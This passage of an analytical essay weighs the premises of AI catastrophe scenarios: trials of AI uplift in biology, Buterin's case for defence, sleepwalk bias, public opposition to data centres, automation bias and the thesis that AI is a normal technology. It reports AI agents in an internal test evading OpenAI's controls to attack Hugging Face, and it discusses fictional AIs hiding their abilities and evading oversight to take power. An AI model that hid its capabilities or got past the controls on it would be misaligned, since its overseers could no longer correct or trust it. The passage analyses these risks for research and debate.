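Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent engineered pandemics. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes a beginner days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to carry out a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which American universities teach to well over 100,000 biology graduates a year.

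This rightly challenges the view that laboratory skill is a single high barrier. But it doesn't account for Aum's failure, since Aum's scientists already had basic skills. The historical cases are also few and mostly involve people trying to build weapons on a large scale, so they may overstate what a small group would need to start an epidemic.

### What AI did for novices

Researchers have tested how much AI helps beginners, an effect they call "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covers tests on biology problems solvable at a computer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a small planning exercise by Reflection, an AI developer, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework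 for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier laboratory pilot.

| Study | Participants | Task | Main models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pilot (2025) | 10 | Hands-on laboratory work | OpenAI's o1 | People with AI did somewhat better, but the group was too small to be sure |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
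| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Problems on a computer, taking up to 13 hours | Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | About four times as accurate with AI |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small number | Five hours of planning | Beam, Kimi K3 | No material help from either model |

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned their participants, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI without its usual safety filters. The core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus, and participants worked with a harmless one. Only four people with AI and five without it completed them all. The trial was designed for much higher success rates, and with so few successes it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

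Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slight harm) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills best by watching.

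One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The organiser warns that such trials may underestimate AI because participants were still learning to use it. For example, 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem, with AI working alone often beating novices who were using it.

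Mistakes by the AI explain part of the disappointing laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI appeared to have chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 per cent) then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, which makes the success rate 41 per cent. So planning errors, often based on bad advice, stopped many people before their manual skill mattered. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have raised the whole group's success rate to 41 per cent.

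Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Robots might replace some of the manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a routine DNA procedure on a laboratory robot. An attacker would still need access to such a robot, and its owner could check what it was making. Even recent systems still have weak judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents real laboratory records and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 per cent of the criteria.

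The evidence that AI supplies knowledge is therefore much stronger than the evidence that knowledge is enough. None of the trials in the table tested whether AI helps trained scientists in the laboratory, where the danger may be greatest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a fivefold benefit to novices in a future trial would correspond to only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, so they evidently thought much of the risk lay elsewhere.

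### Buterin's case for defence

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that defences do not improve in *AI 2027*. He argues that if the best AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-best should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses.

Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings that let infected people isolate might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to immunity might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a cut of that size would just about stop measles from spreading. But Buterin puts the combined effect at 10- to 20-fold or more, and at the low end measles would still spread. The calculation also assumes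 that nearly everyone has the equipment and acts on the warnings.

For defences like these to save more than a few enthusiasts, Buterin says, three conditions must hold:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

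He thinks whether security stays local depends on what governments buy and build over the next few years. He is more optimistic about hacking than most specialists. AI that finds flaws helps attackers at first, but if developers have it too, they can find the flaws before releasing their software. To counter manipulation, he wants a less centralised internet and personal AI that is loyal to its user and warns of tricks. He thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and programmers may be enough if time is short.

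Buterin still favours slowing down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware that does not exempt armed forces. He also supports alignment research and rules to make AI companies more transparent. Unlike many people in AI safety, he argues that hostility to open models and a race to beat China both add to the danger, because defence fails when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He wants publicly available AI and defences that "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He calls his arguments speculative and thinks they become stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive.

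### The replies

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that Buterin's defenders would have no trustworthy AI. In the race ending, nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone, and the leading systems have used their head start to buy out, outcompete or undermine their rivals. These systems could fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. People might not notice, just as few people today treat an AI company's failure to reform its own governance as proof of bad intentions.

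Tom Davidson suggested in the same discussion that employees could ask outside experts for the best defensive ideas and see which ones the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted that enough of them would agree on what an omission meant. He also feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, while Davidson thought six months mattered little if an attacker needed years to build factories and robots.

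Kokotajlo expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. He also concedes that longer timelines would help defenders, that hostility to open models carries risks, and that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. But he does not think defenders can always shield people from attack. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be practical.

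Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he had not yet read Buterin's essay, made a more general objection. If defensive AI naturally keeps ahead, he asked, where was the AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why had nobody built it beforehand? He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. Both examples are evidence that people neglect defences they could put in place. They don't refute Buterin's technical claims, but they make his hopes for deployment look optimistic.

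Kokotajlo's main reply works for a takeover but not for misuse, because a human attacker doesn't control the AI that defenders use. Governments and large companies will also usually have better models and far more money than the attacker. Buterin's argument is therefore stronger against Nielsen's cultist than against Consensus-1. But his support for open models is harder to defend in the misuse case, because a cultist can download them too and remove their safeguards.

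### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom starts from the opposite premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which represents a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Nuclear bombs turned out to be difficult to make, but nobody knew in advance that they would be.

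Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop people from secretly preparing an attack, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million would do this, there would be about 8,000 such people, and a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore considers extreme remedies, including constant surveillance of everyone, but recognises that they could lead to tyranny.

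Bostrom's argument requires only one technology that defences can't stop, so success against airborne viruses can't refute it. Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones. But Bostrom's clearest example is imaginary, and the mere possibility of such a technology is weak evidence that one is near. Buterin also has a good objection to Bostrom's remedy, which is that a surveillance system capable of stopping every attacker would be very useful to an AI or a dictator who captured it.

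### Three security cases from 2026

Both premises can now be compared with events in computer security, where attackers and defenders already use capable AI. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

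Defenders therefore had the new model for about two months before the public had anything similar. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated how far models that anyone can download trailed the leaders, a rough guide to how long such an advantage can last. This is encouraging for Buterin's view that AI can help defenders first. But defenders were first because the company with the strongest model chose to help them, and Buterin doesn't want safety to depend on one leader's good intentions.

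The October flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, tested how quickly defenders could act on what they knew. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026) reports that security researchers found two critical flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and that fixes came out on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), news of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

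This went better than a believer in a vulnerable world might have feared. Defenders found the flaws first and had a fix ready within days of the danger becoming widely known. The weak point was the delay between publishing a fix and installing it on millions of machines, when attackers can study the fix to find the flaws.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies will finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity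 agency confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

Here the defence existed before the attack, because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. Yudkowsky says people rarely prepare like this. But secrecy may not give defenders much time. If two companies found weaknesses independently, others could soon do the same, and much of the world still has to replace its old cryptography.

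Software is also unusually easy to defend. A company can write a patch once and send it to every machine overnight, whereas biological defences such as filters and sensors have to go into buildings one at a time, and somebody has to pay for them before an epidemic begins. The misuse scenario's claim that defences lag is therefore more plausible for biology than for computing. However, a biological attacker must do months of laboratory work that a hacker can skip.

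## Passivity: whether people notice and resist

Air filters and virus sensors protect people only if somebody installs them before an epidemic. Most catastrophe scenarios assume that people won't take such precautions, or that the precautions will fail. This passivity can take four forms. People may fail to notice the danger, notice it but do nothing, act too late, or act in time but achieve nothing.

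| Form of passivity | A scenario that relies on it |
|---|---|
| Not noticing | Sable hides its abilities from the company that built it |
| Noticing without acting | In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society puts up with one harm after another until a shock brings it down |
| Acting too late | Nielsen's cultist gets a virus before institutions have adapted |
| Acting without effect | In *AI 2027*, public fury and congressional subpoenas fail to stop Agent-4 |

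Gradual disempowerment relies on Kulveit and colleagues' view that many people won't see how much influence they are losing, and that those who do won't be able to stop it. Evidence that people care about AI is a problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it hardly affects the story of Sable, because Sable's victims don't know there is anything to worry about.

### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution. Schubert calls this error "sleepwalk bias" and suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it, and forecasters often confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen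 if nobody acts.

The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening if nobody acts. If there is an 80 per cent chance that people act in time, and their action works nine times out of ten, the overall chance is

0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14.

The 50 per cent figure is a good warning, but reporting it as a forecast overstates the danger more than threefold. Schubert adds that forecasters may have a reason to blur the difference. People expect somebody to act, so "there will be a disaster unless we act" alarms few of them, while a flat prediction of disaster may frighten them into preventing it. An optimistic prediction can also defeat itself, by persuading people that they don't need to act.

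The millennium bug shows why this bias is hard to test. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might misread the year 2000, and very little went wrong. But Italy prepared much less and also had few problems. The danger may always have been small, or Italy may have benefited from software that others had already fixed.

Readers of Schubert's essay offered counterexamples. European diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats but launched many of them partly empty. Schubert replied that people do sometimes sleepwalk, but less often than forecasters expect. As one reader pointed out, testing that claim would require a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to assemble. Sleepwalk bias is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of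 selected examples.

Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- People can't easily see it coming, as before the financial crisis of 2008.
- They can see it, but more immediate concerns win, as with climate change.
- Conflict or free-riding keeps them from acting together, as in 1914.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than they thought.

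Most scenario writers could accept all this and still say their own scenario is one of the exceptions. Sudden takeover is fast and hard to see, gradual disempowerment rarely looks urgent, and the race ending of *AI 2027* depends on conflict between countries. Schubert suspects that people expect roughly the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, when it varies from case to case. If so, checking the conditions in each scenario is better than relying on a general belief in human ingenuity or folly.

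### Jedlička's missing mechanisms

Jedlička objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues leave out negative feedback, a response that grows with a problem and counteracts it, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. People appear in these scenarios as onlookers, but Jedlička describes several social processes that could change the course of events.

The first process is interpretation. A rumour that a sound bank is failing can ruin it, because customers act on what they believe. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it.

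People who share an interpretation can then organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, facing a movement of people who have lost work or independence to it. Many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than earlier victims of automation did.

Countries will also differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party has more control over companies. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". Early decisions can also set a country's path for a long time, as when Britain's Parliament chose the gauge for new railway lines in 1846.

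People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try to win it back, which psychologists call reactance. AI that watches or directs people could provoke it. But people can also become attached to AI, and they may then defend it. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak.

Jedlička combines these processes in the idea of a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. A social singularity is a sudden change in society caused by people expecting the technological one. They come to believe that it is close, organise, and react strongly enough to redirect AI development. Their reaction could stop the technology from arriving, which would make the forecast self-defeating in the way Schubert describes.

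Jedlička is right that these scenarios neglect organised opposition, and the processes are well chosen. The social singularity is harder to assess because Jedlička allows it to go in almost any direction. It might halt AI or fail to, and a government that crushed a revolt might be more secure for decades afterwards. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The idea is a good reason to be less confident in one smooth path, but it doesn't establish how much safer people are, especially since a violent conflict over AI could itself do great harm.

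### What became of the machine-breakers

Jedlička's best-known historical example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812. The government suppressed them with about 12,000 soldiers, Parliament made breaking the machines a capital crime, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Manufacturers kept installing machines. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was "often short-lived", so this example shows that people resist but not that resistance works.

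The Swing Riots, the farm unrest of 1830–31, are a better example for Jedlička. Farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that took away their winter work, and the unrest seems to have helped reformers into Parliament. The state hanged 19 labourers and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale for years.

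Later movements have done better without violence. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios can use AI in scripts. After decades of protest, Germany closed its last nuclear reactors the same year, while France went on getting about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. This contrast supports Jedlička's point about divergence between countries, but it is only partly reassuring, because a movement that stops a dangerous AI project in one country may leave a similar project running in another.

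In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow governments or win territory. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, and large crowds made soldiers, officials and business owners more likely to change sides. Chenoweth later found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often in the 2010s, about a third of the time, partly because governments had learned to counter them.

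These movements mostly won by withholding something their opponents needed, such as scripts or obedience, both of which AI could supply. The historical record is therefore evidence against gradual disempowerment in its early stages, while employers and governments still depend on people, but much weaker evidence about its later stages.

### How the defences could weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance briefly. They expect a state with advanced AI to predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any real pressure on the government. They also address the objection that the economy, culture and the state keep one another in check, replying that influence between these systems can work for or against people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway both governments and public attitudes.

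Using one system to protect people from another can also weaken the protector. Letting the state control which AI-made culture can spread would give officials power over what citizens believe. Giving voters more power over the state instead would leave it more exposed to whatever beliefs they had picked up from AI-made culture. Each system also has its own incentives to replace people, so all of them may be weakening at once.

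The tobacco example also supports the view that people eventually resist. When the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, more than 40 per cent of American adults smoked. By the early 2020s, about 11 per cent did. Doctors, courts and voters eventually beat a rich industry that was trying to influence all of them. This took half a century, and millions of people died in the meantime, but people could still give up smoking. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the doctors, judges and voters were all human, and that a society run by AI would have lost these independent critics by the time it needed them. Their argument depends on the critics weakening faster than opposition grows.

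Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, gives another reason why opposition might arrive too late, which is that people are busy rather than apathetic. Institutions rush from one visible crisis to the next, and the experts who should be studying slow dangers spend their time on emergencies. Eventually nobody is left who could challenge the AI's decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, people permanently lose this ability within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they have ways to contest decisions and rules that direct attention to important problems. These figures come from equations that Sahoo chose, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it. The pattern of rushing between crises is familiar from real governments, however.

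### Behaviour in disasters and afterwards

Enrico Quarantelli and other sociologists who interviewed disaster survivors from the 1950s onwards found that crowds rarely scream and trample one another as they do in films. Most people stay fairly calm, help those around them and begin rescues before the professionals arrive. In the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, about 99 per cent of the people below the impact floors got out.

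This counts against one part of Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which riots follow a cyberattack on the power grids of three continents. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many reports of murder and rape among people sheltering in New Orleans turned out to be false, but they led the city to move police from rescue work to stopping looters. Officials who expect the public to panic may also hide a danger, leaving people passive because they don't know about it.

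The same research also gives optimists reason for caution, because people often first respond to an alarm by assuming that nothing serious is wrong and looking around for confirmation of the danger. Many people in the World Trade Center made telephone calls or collected their belongings before leaving. A fire soon confirms the danger, but a slow loss of influence may never do so. Nearly all the evidence is also about disasters, which Quarantelli distinguished from catastrophes. Catastrophes damage most of a region at once and leave few unharmed neighbours to help.

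Covid-19 showed how much people will do once they can see a danger. In April 2020 about half of humanity was living under some kind of lockdown. Preparation for the next pandemic has been much weaker. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion on it over seven to ten years, but Congress never provided most of the money. In 2025 the US government cancelled 22 projects to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind two of the most successful Covid vaccines. Member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement that year, but without the United States, and they postponed the difficult question of how to share virus samples and vaccines.

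One of the worst disasters in living memory produced an enormous response but rather little lasting precaution. This makes it believable that people would act late, as misuse scenarios assume. It matters less in scenarios where the harm builds slowly and visibly, because people can respond while it is happening.

### The votes against data centres

The clearest sign of public resistance to AI so far came on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on whether to restrict the data centres that train and run it. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states. The pollster Alex Lundry counted 47 in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*; Lundry, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota,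 where 430 people voted.

Most results weren't close, and in Lundry's count the side that wanted restrictions won 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected signatures to challenge the city council's rezoning of land for a data centre. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed before the election, but about 80 per cent of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures nationwide.

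Opposition had also grown quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the public is passive. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found that the share of Americans who opposed a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28 per cent in January to half in October. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

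These votes may not have been about catastrophe. Lundry argues that this "wasn't an AI election" and that people were voting about the cost of living. In a national survey that OpenAI paid for, 23 per cent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15 per cent named harms from AI. Only 3 per cent called data centres the most important issue in their vote. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* reports that the researcher Andy Masley reviewed several polls and also concluded that local economic and environmental harms explain the opposition. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) quotes Pew figures that fit this view, in which 39 per cent of Americans think data centres harm the environment and 38 per cent think they raise home energy costs.

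Other evidence suggests that dislike of AI plays a larger part. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026) reports that opinions of data centres were closely tied to opinions of AI in a survey of 6,872 registered voters. Masley observed that AI data centres are noticeably less popular than ordinary ones. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that physical effects can't be the main objection, because data centres are now less popular than coal plants, which do much more harm to their neighbours' health. The comparison doesn't establish this, since people may misjudge the effects of either. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) suggests a third explanation, reporting that many people care most about how a data centre would affect life in their community.

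The answers also depend on how the question is asked. The survey that OpenAI paid for asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 per cent said yes and went on to answer "a lot" or "some". Because wording can change the results this much, polls can't show exactly how much of the opposition is about AI. Even the 15 per cent who named harms from AI may have been thinking of jobs or fake videos rather than extinction.

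People can help prevent a catastrophe without fearing one, though. If enough towns refuse data centres, AI companies will have less computing power, whatever the voters' reasons. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* notes that opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing Claude but can still object to a building at a council meeting. However, a company can build in another county or country, and the votes don't affect what happens inside existing data centres.

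One of Lundry's results is less encouraging for those who hope voters will demand precautions against AI catastrophe. Restrictions won an average of 81 per cent in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres, but only 51 per cent when the measure set up a procedure and didn't mention data centres. The second average comes from only five measures, including the one that failed in Harwood. Still, most proposals for making AI safer are procedures, such as inspections and tests before release, which are harder for voters to picture than a nearby data centre.

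### Deferring to machines

People may also fail to notice a problem because they trust the machine that should have pointed it out, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that was usually right about when to act. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it, even though both groups had the same gauge readings.

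Experts can also defer to incorrect automated advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. An oversight committee that relied on AI for its information could make the same mistake. But these experiments measure attention during a task, and people who miss a warning in one may still oppose AI politically, for example by voting against a data centre. Skitka and colleagues also found that people made fewer such errors when they knew they would be held accountable for their accuracy, so institutions can reduce the problem.

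Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something similar in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using AI models to classify them so that no one had to read private messages. They checked whether Claude might encourage false beliefs, make moral judgements for users, or take over decisions that ought to express users' own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what happened next, they mostly measured the potential for harm.

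| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

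In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy, or wrote messages to their partners that the users sent unchanged. Some users regretted it afterwards, commonly complaining that "it wasn't me". But users seldom pushed back. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. The share of such conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but the mix of users who give ratings may have changed.

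The approval ratings are the most relevant result here, because users who had adopted false beliefs were more satisfied than average, and people can't resist a loss of judgement that they enjoy and don't recognise. However, severe cases were very rare, even if they would add up to 76,000 a day at a service with 100 million daily conversations. The study covers one company's product and doesn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. The classifier came within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Two of the study's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study is about private life and shows no loss of influence over governments or companies. People who let Claude write their personal messages may still take part in local politics.

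### Speed and concealment in a takeover

People can stop a disaster only if they detect it and act before the damage becomes irreversible. Suppose a government needs two years to pass and enforce a law, and public anger could cut that to one. If people are losing influence over 30 years, either is fast enough, so the outcome depends on whether enough of them care to begin. If an AI system needs two weeks to seize power after the first visible sign, the law would come too late however angry the public was.

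Concealment gives people less time to respond, even if events move at the same speed. Sable's makers would act if they knew what it could do, and the victims in *AI 2027* don't know they are infected. Neither story depends on the public being apathetic at the decisive moment, so evidence that people protest, or that they behave calmly in disasters, doesn't weaken either story much.

The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that AI systems can escape attention for a short time, since OpenAI learned of it only afterwards. But the agents left messages and written reasoning that let investigators reconstruct much of the attack. Hiding a plan for months from people who are watching for it is much harder than going unnoticed for days when no one is looking.

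Apathy matters more before the takeover begins. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to persuade people to stop companies from building a system like Sable, while there is still time to act, even if there would be none once an attack began. A takeover story therefore has to explain why earlier and weaker systems didn't alarm people enough. Those systems may have behaved well, hidden what they did, or misbehaved in public while governments kept going because they feared a rival. *AI 2027* gives the last of these explanations. In that scenario the public notices in time, but the decision goes against it by two votes.

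## The premises of those who reject the scenarios

Finding a doubtful premise in a catastrophe scenario doesn't show that the future is safe, because people who expect things to go well rely on premises too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, state theirs more openly than most sceptics do in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They describe the essay as a statement of a worldview and give no probabilities, but their case depends on four claims:

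1. Adoption is slow. Companies and governments will take decades to put powerful AI to work, however fast the research goes.
2. Institutions adapt. Regulators, courts and markets will correct dangerous practices, as they did with steamboats and aircraft.
3. People can control an AI system without matching its intelligence.
4. Resilience works. Society can limit the damage from accidents and attacks with defences that don't depend on the AI behaving well.

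### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from building a product with it and from people using that product. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, so electricity barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Caution also slows adoption. One company's software for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

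Their figures on the use of AI are old. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), reports that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts this part of their thesis because economic growth was still average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. AI's ability to do whole jobs is rising quickly, though. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that AI systems completed 2.5 per cent of a set of freelance projects in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026, although they still failed about five in six.

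The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed. But slow adoption would protect people only from harms that require wide adoption, such as gradual disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the follow-up that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. AI companies don't have to wait either when they use their own systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that risks arise mainly from deployment.

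### Control without equal intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the assumption in takeover scenarios that a much more intelligent machine would get around any controls people devised. They argue that the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained power through tools. An AI system would therefore face people who also had AI. In chess, where fast calculation decides the game, a human working with an AI adds almost nothing, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. They make two testable predictions, that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

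Those who reject the scenarios don't want a person to approve every action, since that person would either slow the system down or approve actions without checking them. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security, such as giving a system only the access it needs, stopping it automatically at set limits, and using simpler, more reliable AI to monitor more capable systems. They also expect organisations to try a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, an organisation would stop using it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

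The Hugging Face attack counts against this premise, since the agents got past OpenAI's controls unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better engineering would have stopped them. They may be right, but safety would then depend on how carefully competing companies apply the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to encourage care, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. That incentive is strongest when the company using the AI suffers from its mistakes, but in July much of the harm fell on others.

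### Institutions that adapt and defences that hold

*AI as Normal Technology* describes a mixed historical record on safety. Mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was known for caution and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Harms from social media were hard to trace to a particular product, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism doesn't extend to coups or military arms races.

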